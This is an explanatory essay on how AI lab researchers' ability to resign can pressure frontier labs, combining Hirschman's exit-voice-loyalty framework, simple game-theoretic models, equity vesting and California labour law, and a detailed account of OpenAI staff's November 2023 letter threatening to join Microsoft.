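# Researchers' threat to quit as a check on frontier AI labs

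## What exit, voice and loyalty mean, and who can leave a frontier lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These labs need researchers who know how to build such models, but there are few of them, and rival labs would like to hire them. Can researchers change how their employer behaves by being ready to leave?

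Researchers usually see a new model and its test results before customers or regulators do, so they are among the first who could object. Their manager also has a reason to listen if half the team might leave for a competitor next month and would be hard to replace. How strong that reason is depends on what each side would lose from a departure, and on whether the manager believes that anyone will really leave.

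### Hirschman's three terms

The usual terms for discussing threats to quit come from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. Hirschman described two basic ways people respond when an organisation they belong to, work for or buy from gets worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer switches brands, an employee resigns or a citizen emigrates. Voice means trying to change the organisation from within, by complaint, petition or protest.

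Hirschman associated exit with economics and voice with politics. Exit works through a market, because people need somewhere else to go. They can leave without explaining why, so management sees only that they are leaving and has to work out the reason. Voice takes more effort and is more awkward for everyone, but management learns what is wrong.

Loyalty is attachment to the organisation. It delays exit and can make a member try voice first. A loyal member may well be troublesome, because they stay and complain when someone less attached would already have left.

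Suppose the teaching at a school has got worse. One family moves its child to the school across town. Another stays and writes to the head teacher every few weeks. A third parent could afford to move her daughter, but she went to the school herself and is fond of it, so she puts the decision off and goes to the parents' meetings. If she then tells the head that her daughter will leave in September unless the school finds a proper maths teacher, she is using voice and exit together. She has said what she wants, and her daughter's possible departure gives the head a reason to act. A researcher's threat to quit combines voice and exit in the same way.

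People at AI labs are often loyal to a mission, a group of colleagues or a technical approach rather than to the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has expressed concern about new people joining for the money instead of the mission, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Someone who came for the mission has a motive to speak up when the company seems to depart from it, and perhaps to leave if speaking up fails, while someone who came for the pay has little reason to do either over a safety decision. But attachment to a mission can also keep people at a lab long after they have become unhappy, for instance if they expect a less careful person to take over their work.

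### What a researcher gives up by leaving

Most American employment is "at will", meaning either side can end it at any time without giving a reason, within limits set by laws against things like discrimination and retaliation. A researcher can therefore leave a lab more or less whenever they like, but the lab can also dismiss a researcher who talks about leaving.

Leaving is expensive because much of the pay is equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to shares. Employees earn their equity in instalments over several years, a process called vesting. If they leave, they lose the unvested part. Many companies add a "cliff", an initial period in which nothing vests. Typically, the first 25% of the package vests after a year (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*).

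A researcher might hold a $4 million grant that vests over four years, with a one-year cliff and equal monthly instalments after that. Resigning after eleven months would mean losing the whole grant. After eighteen months, $1.5 million would have vested, and resigning would mean losing the other $2.5 million. The loss also depends on the company's value. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in late 2024 and at $852 billion in August 2026. The share price rose proportionally less because the company issued new shares in between, but anyone who left with an unvested grant from 2024 gave up a large gain on top of the original amount.

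Competition for staff has already softened these terms a little. OpenAI cut its cliff from the standard twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would drop the wait altogether, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer. OpenAI's stated aim was to let new employees take risks without worrying that they might lose their jobs before their first equity arrived, as Nusca (2025) reports in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, and Walker reads the change as a recruiting move. Although the stated aim had nothing to do with dissent, the change makes an early exit cheaper. With no cliff, and the same monthly instalments from the start, the researcher in the example could leave after five months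 with about $400,000, but would still give up the unvested rest of the grant, which is the main cost of leaving.

The financial cost of leaving depends on where a researcher goes. A rival lab that badly wants someone can offer new equity to make up for what the old employer keeps, so a researcher who moves there may lose very little. One who leaves for a university or a charity, or who stops working, usually has nobody to cover the loss.

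Employees with vested shares in a private company also can't sell them on a stock exchange. Companies get round this with tender offers, arranged sales in which staff can sell some of their shares to investors or back to the company. In December 2024 OpenAI arranged for about 400 current and former employees to sell shares to the Japanese investment group SoftBank at $210 each (Goldman, 2024). Somebody who sold 10,000 shares would have received $2.1 million before tax. The August 2026 offer was far bigger, at about $7 billion, and OpenAI itself bought the shares, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. 李's *IPO前再套现*, a Chinese-language report on that sale, puts the total for three such rounds at more than $15 billion.

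It isn't clear whether tender offers make researchers more or less willing to resign or speak out. A researcher with several million dollars can afford to resign on principle or take a much lower salary elsewhere. A researcher who expects the next sale in six months has a reason to keep quiet until then. A stock-market listing would weaken that incentive, since staff could sell vested shares on the exchange, typically after an initial waiting period. Anthropic applied to list on Nasdaq in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, and OpenAI confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June, as 李 notes. Meanwhile, the prospect of a listing attracts researchers. Axios found that some want equity in one of the two companies before it goes public.

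### Where a researcher can go

A researcher's outside option is the best alternative available on leaving, counting pay, equity and the work itself. The most sought-after researchers have very good outside options. Axios reported that within a couple of months in 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab within a year, and was reported days later to be rejoining OpenAI. Meta spent heavily on prominent recruits and soon lost several of them, some to OpenAI.

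These moves show that well-known researchers can change employers quickly, but they are poor evidence that researchers do so because of how an employer behaves. Weng said that being a co-founder had taken a toll on her health and that she wanted a narrower job, and Axios presents none of the moves as a protest. It lists the motives as money, access to computing power, influence over what a company builds, freedom to follow a preferred technical approach, status and ambition. It also mentions ideological differences, the motive that would matter most here.

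Several of these motives also limit where a researcher can go. Only a handful of companies have the computing power that frontier research needs, so a researcher who wants to keep doing the same work has to pick from a short list. That may be enough for someone whose complaint is about one company, but it is less useful to someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, because the next lab will probably be doing much the same thing. The labs also invest in each other, buy each other's services and rely on the same cloud providers.

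When a researcher leaves, the lab has to hire a replacement, absorb delays and manage without some of what that person knew, and a rival may gain. Research teams depend on trust and knowledge built over years of working together, so a departure can also interrupt a project and unsettle those who remain. Managers therefore have a reason to avoid losing people, though it is much stronger for a few leading researchers than for the average employee.

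A mobility restriction is any contract, law or agreement between employers that makes it harder for workers to move to a rival. The best-known kind is the noncompete, a contract term that bars a worker from joining or founding a competitor for a set time after leaving. Under garden leave, a worker who has given notice is still paid for a period but may not work for anyone else. In a no-poach agreement, employers promise not to recruit each other's staff.

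California, where most of these labs have their headquarters, does not enforce noncompetes against employees. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), voids contracts that restrain a person from a lawful profession, trade or business, with some exceptions. By contrast, most American states enforce a noncompete if its length and geographical reach are reasonable, according to the law firm Seyfarth's guide to California employment rules, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). California employers also can't penalize people for joining a competitor, though CalChamber's *Noncompetition Agreements Generally Prohibited* notes an exception for terms needed to protect trade secrets.

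OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements, so most of their researchers can resign on a Friday and start at the other company on Monday. They can't take confidential information with them. Apple is suing OpenAI, which more than 400 former Apple employees have joined, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract secrets from prospective hires. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where California's rule on noncompetes doesn't apply.

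### What staff might try to check, and by what means

Researchers could use this freedom to influence quite different decisions, and success with one kind is weak evidence about the others.

A lab's safety decisions include whether to release a model, how long to test it first, and how much computing power to set aside for safety research. The lab makes most of these internally, in small steps, and competent colleagues disagree about them, so it is hard to say when a researcher ought to quit. Separately, the lab chooses its customers and the uses it allows, such as whether to sell to an army or a police force and what to let them do with the model. These choices often involve a contract with a named customer, which makes an objection easier to state and easier for colleagues to support.

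Another issue is who governs the company, meaning who sits on the board, who runs the business and who holds the votes. Such a change can be sudden and public, as in November 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Staff's financial interest also varies with the issue. If they think a change of leadership will damage the company, opposing it protects the value of their shares. Asking the company to delay a profitable model may lower that value.

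Some employees also have a formal role in governance. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, generally has the authority to elect the directors who will make up a majority of the board. A company organised by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Employees other than the co-founders will receive a special class of share, which Anthropic describes as carrying no economic rights and votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is an unusually concrete form of voice, and employees can use it without threatening to leave. But it is narrow, and if Mowshowitz is right, they need the founders' support to overrule the trust.

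Staff can press a demand in several ways, and the method they use affects what we can conclude from a later success or failure. When staff threaten to quit, they say they will leave if the company takes a certain action or refuses to take one, so the company can still keep them by giving way. The threat works only if it is credible, meaning that managers believe staff will carry it out.

Once an employee has resigned, the company can no longer keep them by changing course. The State of AI describes an employee named Coxon who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned the same year, telling the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. Any effect of such a resignation has to come through other people, such as colleagues who think of following, or journalists, customers and lawmakers who take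 notice.

A petition with no threat to quit is voice alone, because the signatories keep working whatever the answer. It can also address someone other than the employer. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic staff jointly called on the United States to control the pace of AI development, according to a headline on the Chinese news site that published 李's report. Their companies could not have fully met that request, because it concerned the whole industry.

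Real cases do not always fit one category. If several hundred people at one lab sign a petition, their managers may start to wonder how many of them might leave, even if the petition never mentions leaving. A single resignation may have the same effect when colleagues openly share the complaint. But a manager's private guess about who might leave is much harder to document than a written demand with a condition attached, so it is also harder to show that the guess changed a decision.

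## When a threat to leave changes an employer's decision

Hirschman made his argument about exit and voice mostly in words. Political scientists have since rewritten it as games, small mathematical models in which each side picks its best move while expecting the other to do the same. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) models a government and a citizen, and its game fits a lab and a researcher with very little change.

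### The game, one move at a time

Suppose a lab cuts a safety test that one of its researchers wanted, in order to release a new AI system a few weeks earlier. The lab gains from the earlier release, and the researcher loses something they cared about. In the formal model, this gain and this loss are both 1, and everything else is measured in that unit.

The researcher moves first. They can leave, stay and say nothing, or object. Objecting costs them *c*, which covers the effort and the risk of annoying the people who decide on their pay. If they object, the lab either restores the test or refuses. After a refusal, the researcher chooses again between leaving and staying. Two more quantities settle the outcome:

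- *E* is what the researcher gets by leaving, measured against staying on without the test, which counts as 0. It is negative if leaving would make them worse off.
- *L* is what the lab gains from keeping this researcher.

| What happens | Researcher gets | Lab gets |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher leaves without objecting | *E* | 1 |
| Researcher stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| Researcher objects, lab restores the test | 1 − *c* | *L* |
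| Researcher objects, lab refuses, researcher leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| Researcher objects, lab refuses, researcher stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

Solving such a game means starting at the last move and working backwards. By then the lab has refused, and the researcher has already spent *c* whether they stay or leave, so they leave only if *E* is positive. In the model, a threat is credible only if leaving is the researcher's better choice after the lab has refused. An angry warning beforehand makes no difference unless it changes *E*.

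If *E* is zero or negative, the lab can work out in advance that the researcher will stay after a refusal. The lab then gets 1 + *L* by refusing and only *L* by giving way, so it refuses however large *L* is. Managers may ignore even a researcher they think is irreplaceable, because they know the researcher will stay.

If *E* is positive, the researcher leaves if the lab refuses, and the lab gets 1. If the lab gives way, it gets *L*. So the lab gives way only if *L* is greater than 1, meaning that it values keeping the researcher more than cutting the test. Clark and colleagues call such an organisation dependent on the member, and they call one that would rather keep what it took autonomous. An autonomous lab may be sorry to lose the researcher, but it will still release the model on the new schedule.

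Suppose *c* is 0.1 and *L* is 3, so the lab is dependent. A researcher whose *E* is 0.2 objects, gets the test back and ends up with 0.9. If *E* were −0.2, perhaps because most of their equity hadn't vested, they would keep quiet, knowing that the lab would refuse. With an offer elsewhere worth 0.95, they would leave without objecting, because getting the test back would be worth only 0.9 to them after subtracting *c*.

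*E* depends on how a researcher feels about the work and their colleagues as well as on money, which makes it hard for a manager to estimate. Someone who would hate to keep working on an untested model may have a positive *E* even with a large pay cut, while someone who loves their team may have a negative *E* despite a generous offer from a rival.

The model departs from Hirschman on two points. Clark and colleagues argue that voice works only when exit is credible, and that Hirschman had this backwards when he wrote that people often decide whether to exit based on how well voice is likely to work. They also argue that a good exit option gives a member no influence over an organisation that can do without them.

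Much of the disagreement comes from assuming different kinds of problem. Hirschman was writing about a decline that nobody chose and that management would want to fix once it knew, while Clark and colleagues are writing about a deliberate decision. A lab can have both sorts of problem. If a test is giving wrong results because of a software bug, the researcher only needs to tell someone. If managers cut the test on purpose to save three weeks, they already know what the researcher will tell them, and a complaint without a threat to leave gives them little reason to change their minds. It might still work if the researcher can show that the test matters more than managers thought.

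### Bluffs, and influence that leaves no record

So far each side has known everything about the other. In practice a manager can only guess at *E*, which makes bluffing possible.

Let *p* be the manager's estimate of the chance that the researcher would really leave. Giving way still yields *L*. Refusing yields 1 for certain, plus *L* if the researcher is bluffing, for an average of 1 + (1 − *p*)*L*. Giving way is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1/*L*, which is one in three if *L* is 3 and two in three if *L* is 1.5.

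A researcher who doesn't intend to leave can therefore still change the employer's decision, if the manager can't tell them apart from someone who does. Clark and colleagues advise researchers in this position to avoid revealing that they plan to stay. For example, a manager is unlikely to believe a resignation threat in January from a researcher who has just told the team they're counting on next spring's tender offer.

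Researchers can misjudge the lab too. A researcher who wrongly believes that the lab depends on them will object, be refused and leave, which would never happen if both sides had full information. A researcher may also leave without objecting because they doubt the lab would listen, even though it would have given way to keep them. Clark and colleagues conclude that uncertainty, if anything, tends to help an organisation's members, because those who can't credibly threaten to leave gain from it while the organisation gains nothing.

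The extended version of the game adds an earlier move, in which the organisation decides whether to take the benefit away. A lab that depends on the researcher and knows they would leave if it cut the test doesn't cut it, so nobody objects or resigns. The most powerful members hardly ever need to use voice, because managers have already taken what they want into account.

The influence researchers gain from being able to quit is hard to measure from outside. Open disputes happen mostly when managers have misjudged their staff or don't much need them, so the disputes that reach the newspapers are a skewed sample, and counting wins and losses among them could easily understate that influence. A quiet year at a lab doesn't prove that researchers have hidden influence, either. Managers may be avoiding plans that would drive researchers away, but researchers may also be content, or unhappy and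 unable to afford to leave.

### Why easy exit can weaken voice

Hirschman argued that exit can both strengthen and weaken voice. He wrote that "the effectiveness of the voice mechanism is strengthened by the possibility of exit", which is close to the logic of the game. But he also argued that easy exit weakens voice, because the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained hardest, tend to leave first. They notice a decline early and will put up with more trouble to escape it.

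He took the idea from the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly even though lorries competed with them for long-distance freight. The customers who would have complained the most had switched to lorries, and their leaving didn't hurt the railway much because it could make up the lost revenue from public funds.

At a lab, the equivalent would be a safety team whose most worried members resign one by one over two or three years, each with a good reason and perhaps a good job to go to. When a serious dispute arises, the people who would have organised a letter have already left.

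Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006) showed how both of Hirschman's claims can hold at once. In the model, the members of an organisation first decide whether to organise. The organisation then sets a policy between 0, which is best for its leaders, and 1, which is best for the members. If the members leave, they get a payoff *s* (for staff) and the leaders get *m* (for management). Because *s* and *m* add up to less than 1, some policy would always leave both sides better off than a departure.

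Staff who don't organise get a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Management sets the policy at *s*, just enough to stop them leaving, and keeps the rest. Staff who organise lose *w* but can then bargain, and Gehlbach assumes the two sides split the gains from staying together equally. The policy is then (1 + *s* − *m*)/2, so staff organise only if *w* is less than (1 − *s* − *m*)/2.

A better exit option therefore improves the policy whether or not staff organise. But it improves the take-it-or-leave-it offer by its full amount and the bargained policy by only half as much, so the advantage of organising shrinks. Here is what happens with *w* at 0.2:

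| *s* | *m* | Policy if staff organise | Same, less the cost | Policy if they don't | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Organise |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Stay silent |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Stay silent |

In the second row, staff have much better jobs to go to than in the first. They stop organising but have more influence, and the policy improves from 0.5 to 0.6. In the third row, management is much less worried about losing staff. Staff are silent here too, because bargaining would gain them too little to be worth the effort, but the policy is bad. Gehlbach gives the example of Russian workers in the 1990s, who often put up with long wage delays without organising. The delays were concentrated at firms that dominated the local labour market and so had little to fear from people quitting.

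The model is less helpful for predicting who leaves first, since its members are identical and nobody leaves in equilibrium. Gehlbach writes that a fuller version would need, among other things, members who differ from one another. Leaders might then let some members leave, or even encourage them to. The East German government pushed some of its most outspoken critics to emigrate to the West, while keeping protest at home dangerous. A company might likewise be relieved when its most persistent critic finds another job.

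Loyalty can work in two ways here, and people who join a lab for its mission may feel both. It may make leaving more painful, which Gehlbach treats as a tax on exit. If it lowers *s* from 0.6 to 0.2, staff move from the second row of the table to the first. They organise and speak up, but end up with 0.3 after the cost of organising, whereas before they got 0.6 without having to organise. Loyalty can also make people feel that they ought to speak up, which lowers *w* and leaves them better off if the cost is low enough for them to organise at all. For a researcher who believes that no other lab could do the work safely, loyalty acts mostly as a tax on exit, and managers who know this have less reason to give way.

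Some evidence from ordinary workplaces suggests that people who can use voice are less likely to quit. Freeman, in *The Exit-Voice Tradeoff in the Labor Market*, treated trade unions as a form of voice and quitting as exit. Using several large American datasets, he found that union members left their jobs significantly less often than other workers. He argued that an important reason was grievance procedures, which give dissatisfied workers an alternative to quitting.

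Freeman found that most of the gap in quitting between union and non-union workers came from unions changing what workers did, rather than from people who tend to stay being more likely to join a union. His statistical method accounted for lasting differences between workers. The result supports Hirschman's view of exit and voice as alternatives. It is weaker evidence about AI labs, because a grievance procedure typically covers matters like discipline and pay under an existing contract and wouldn't normally let a worker contest a product launch.

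In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa criticises some of the recent work on exit for concluding that power comes only from being able to leave easily. He argues that people with few ways out have more reason to act together, which the models in that work leave out. In earlier work on policy change in Japan, which Gehlbach describes, Schoppa found that reform was most likely when exit was either rare, so that people stayed and complained, or very common. Reform was less likely in between, when enough people had left to weaken the complaints but not enough to alarm anyone in charge. A lab that loses two or three unhappy researchers a year could well be in that position.

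### The fear of going alone

Few researchers are important enough for one departure to change a launch, so in most disputes a threat needs many people behind it. Gehlbach assumes that members organise whenever it would benefit them, and calls this the key assumption of his model. The model therefore leaves out how hard it can be to organise people even when they would benefit.

If a lab would give way only when a hundred people were about to leave, a researcher who resigned alone would lose their unvested equity and change nothing. The same researcher could tip the decision if ninety-nine colleagues had already committed to leaving. Each researcher's best choice therefore depends on what they expect the others to do. Staff with the same opinions could end up in either of two stable situations, one in which nobody commits to leaving because nobody else has, and one in which a large group commits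 together.

To threaten to leave together, researchers need common knowledge of their opposition, which means that everyone knows how many others object and also knows that the others know it. Private agreement isn't enough, because two hundred people may all dislike a decision while each believes that they are in a small minority.

A public list of names with a running count shows researchers how many others have signed. Someone unwilling to be the third person to sign may be comfortable being the three-hundredth, since managers can't easily punish three hundred people. An organiser can make signing safer still by keeping the names private until the list reaches an agreed number.

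A long list of signatories makes the lab more likely to give way, in which case everyone keeps their job. This makes signing less risky, but it also makes each signature weaker evidence that the person would leave, because some people will sign expecting never to have to act on it. Others may reason that if a hundred and fifty colleagues do leave, one more won't matter, and stay. So a manager has to judge how many of the signatories would actually leave. Signatures from people who already have a written offer from another lab should count for more.

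East Germany in 1989 is the best-known case of exit helping people to coordinate. Hirschman (1993) revisited his theory in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* because events there didn't fit it well. Emigration and protest had previously been mainly alternatives, but that year many people fled to West Germany while growing crowds demonstrated in the cities, and together they brought down the government. Some of the Leipzig demonstrators chanted that they were staying. Activists there later explained that the chant could mean they were staying even though they didn't like it, or that the authorities would never get rid of them.

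One explanation is that those who remained learned something new from each departure. Gehlbach points out that public discussion had been so restricted that people didn't know how unhappy their neighbours were. When tens of thousands left through Hungary, the others could see how widespread the discontent was and how little the government could do about it, so they had less reason to fear protesting alone. But Pfaff and Kim, whom Gehlbach cites, found that across East German localities protest rose with emigration at first, then fell where emigration was very high. Similarly, a few well-publicised resignations might encourage colleagues at a lab to speak, while a mass departure would leave hardly anyone to do it.

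The East German case does less to decide between the theories than it may seem to. Clark and colleagues hold that East Germans kept quiet before 1989 because they had no credible way out, and that the open border gave them one. But Gehlbach, following Hirschman, stresses that leaving had been more feasible for them than for other people in the Soviet bloc, and that this was partly why they protested less. He adds that protest had become safer by 1989, since the Soviet Union had not intervened against reform in Poland and Hungary. Because so much changed within a few months, nobody can say how much of the protest the open border caused.

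### An illustrative example in dollars

In a hypothetical example, a disputed launch is worth $500 million to a lab, and each researcher who leaves costs it $5 million. The lab gives way only if it expects more than 100 departures, since 100 would cost as much as the launch is worth.

After the launch, 150 of the researchers would quit even if it cost them $1 million each, but only 40 would if it cost $5 million. A researcher might lose $1 million by moving to a rival lab and $5 million by taking a university job.

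| Personal loss from leaving | What the lab expects | Departures | Cost to the lab | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | All 150 mean it | 150 | $750 million | Lab gives way |
| $1 million | Half are bluffing | 75 | $375 million | Launch goes ahead |
| $5 million | All 40 mean it | 40 | $200 million | Launch goes ahead |

In the first two rows, the researchers have the same opinions and offers, and all 150 would leave. The only difference is how many the manager believes will leave. To stop the launch, the researchers have to persuade the lab that more than two-thirds of them will. If they fail, the lab launches a $500 million product and loses staff worth $750 million. Both sides would have been better off if the threat had been more convincing.

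The lab might try to pay people to stay. A $4 million bonus would raise what each person would lose by leaving to $5 million, and 110 of the 150 would take it, at a cost of $440 million. Losing the other 40 would cost $200 million, bringing the total to $640 million, so cancelling the launch is cheaper. But this depends on how many people a smaller bonus would keep. If $2 million were enough for all 150, the lab could pay $300 million and launch.

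Hirschman's worry about the most concerned leaving first also applies here. The 40 people who would accept a loss of $5 million are presumably those who care most. If they had all resigned the year before over something smaller, 110 of the original 150 would remain. Even if those 110 were as willing to leave as before, and still numerous enough to stop the launch, the lab would have to believe that more than 90% of them would go, which leaves much less room for doubt.

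Changes to the other figures matter just as much. Automation could reduce the $5 million each departure costs the lab, and a noncompete could raise the $1 million that leaving costs the researcher.

In practice, some departures would hurt a lab more than others. Losing the five people who understand a training run could do more damage than losing fifty others, and if a whole team leaves at once, there may be nobody to train its replacements. A lab might also refuse a demand even when losing the staff would hurt it more than agreeing, because it expects that giving in would invite more demands. The number of leavers needed to change its decision would then rise above 100.

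### What staff want, and where they go

The same arithmetic applies when researchers threaten to leave over a safety measure. Suppose the lab's board wants to hold back a model for six months of testing, and 150 researchers would leave over the delay because they think it pointless, or because they own shares and expect a rival to get ahead. If the delay is worth $500 million to the lab, the threat works just as well, and the lab drops the testing. Clark and colleagues make the same point about governments. Giving in to a citizen is not inherently good, because what the citizen lost may have been an unfair advantage over other people.

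The threat to leave also gives the most influence to people with the best job offers, who may not be the best judges of risk. Clark and colleagues suggest that the American government rescued banks faster than car makers in 2008 partly because financial firms could more credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere. If rival labs offer higher pay to researchers who improve models' capabilities than to those who test models, managers will have more reason to worry about losing the first group.

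If the lab refuses and the researchers quit, it loses $5 million for each of them, but part of that loss may be a gain to whichever rival hires them. If they do much the same work there, the field may not slow down, apart from a few months of disruption while they settle in. It might even speed up if the new employer can give them more computing power.

A researcher who moves to a university or stops working does take some effort away from frontier development. But in the example, only 40 people would leave on those terms, and the lab would gain more from launching than it would lose from their departure.

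## The November 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff

On November 20, 2023, most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the company's board resigned. Two days later, they had won most of their demands. No other frontier lab has faced a written threat to quit from nearly its whole staff, so this is the best real case to compare with the theory.

The dispute was about who should control OpenAI. A nonprofit's board governed the company, and its directors had a duty to put building AI that benefits humanity ahead of profit. Investors and employees held stakes in the nonprofit's for-profit subsidiary but couldn't vote the directors out. Under the bylaws, a majority of the directors could remove any other director without warning.

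OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington.

### From the dismissal to the new board

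Much of what we know about those days comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought against Altman and OpenAI over its shift away from being a nonprofit. The case made many private messages public, and most of the main figures testified under oath. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that for at least a year he had considered proposing Altman's removal, but it wasn't feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman. He eventually sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Sutskever and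 the three outside directors signed the document dismissing Altman on Thursday, November 16, 2023.

The directors announced Altman's firing at about noon on Friday in San Francisco, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman, whom they had also removed from the board, resigned within hours, and so did three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning. He testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors afterwards, as Courthouse News reports in *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

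By Saturday several investors were pressing for Altman's return. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and take him back, but a deadline passed without a deal. That weekend the directors also talked to Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks were brief, and he recalled that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles.

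On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and dozens of employees announced they were resigning. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. Its first members would include the three researchers who had resigned on Friday, according to Axios' *Microsoft hires Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to lead new AI research* (2023).

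The staff letter became public on Monday, November 20. Late the next evening in San Francisco (November 22 on the East Coast), OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, would chair a new board whose other members were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman and Brockman returned to the company but not to its board, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation.

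### What the staff demanded

The employees wrote that the way the board had removed Altman and Brockman had "undermined our mission and company". They also objected that the directors had replaced Murati after two days, and said they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care". They wanted the current directors to appoint two new lead independent directors, reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then all resign. They suggested Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year, as the new directors.

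The staff wrote that if the board refused their demands, they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft. "May choose" is weaker than "will", although they added that they would take this step imminently. They also told the board that they had jobs to go to, in a sentence that Windows Central used for its headline, *Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees*. None of their demands concerned how OpenAI tested or released its models.

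The number of signatures depends on the time of the count. By Monday morning, more than 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed, according to Fox Business' *Microsoft adds Sam Altman in poker-player move as OpenAI left twisting*. By that evening, over 700 had signed, as Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*. Later counts were 738, 745 and 747, and Field gives more than 750. Each of these later counts is at least 95% of the staff.

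Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever's signature was more surprising because he had signed the dismissal four days earlier and was among the board members the letter called on to resign. He posted that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions, as Fortune (2023) reported that day. He had misjudged how the staff would react, and said in his deposition that he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. The models of exit would predict an open fight after such a misjudgment.

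### Why leaving was a realistic option

When hundreds of people resign together, they usually have to find new jobs individually and probably end up in different places, which makes a mass threat to quit less credible. OpenAI's staff, however, could expect to keep the same boss and most of their colleagues, at a company with plenty of computing power. California law would also have prevented any noncompete from delaying their move.

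The offer was less solid than the letter implied. Microsoft had agreed only verbally to match employees' pay, according to a Business Insider report summarised in Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*. One employee doubted that Microsoft would compensate people for the OpenAI equity they'd lose. Nadella's later testimony suggests that the company was serious. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, and it estimated that bringing over Altman and his team could cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. Spread evenly over 770 people, that would be about $32 million each. But employees deciding whether to sign on Monday morning could not have known about that estimate.

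Some of them also had other places to go. Jones writes that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, was competing with Nadella to recruit them. Murati texted Nadella on Monday to ask for a public show of support, because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, who had founded xAI that year.

The staff had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Employees held "profit participation units", claims on part of the company's future profits, rather than ordinary shares, and the sale would let them turn some of these units into cash. Analysts at SemiAnalysis estimated that key employees' units would have been worth more than $10 million each, and assumed after the dismissal that the sale would not happen.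 A typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years, according to Sohail. After Altman returned, The Information reported that the sale would go ahead.

Equity usually makes employees reluctant to leave. OpenAI's exit contracts added to this reluctance, because departing employees who refused to sign a nondisparagement agreement could lose even their vested equity. But Sam Altman's dismissal had already put employees' equity at risk, whether they stayed or left. How much value it kept depended mostly on how many of their colleagues left.

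A hypothetical employee has units that would fetch $2 million in the sale. Microsoft's offer is worth $1 million to them, allowing for the chance that Microsoft might not fully keep its verbal promise.

| What happens | Employee stays at OpenAI | Employee joins Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Board gives way | $2 million | No need to move |
| Board refuses, most colleagues stay | $1.5 million | $1 million |
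| Board refuses, most colleagues leave | Almost nothing | $1 million |

This employee doesn't want to work at Microsoft and would much prefer the board to give way. But if the board refuses, they should leave as long as they think there is more than a one-in-three chance that most of their colleagues will leave too. At exactly one in three, staying is worth two-thirds of $1.5 million on average, or $1 million, the same as Microsoft's offer.

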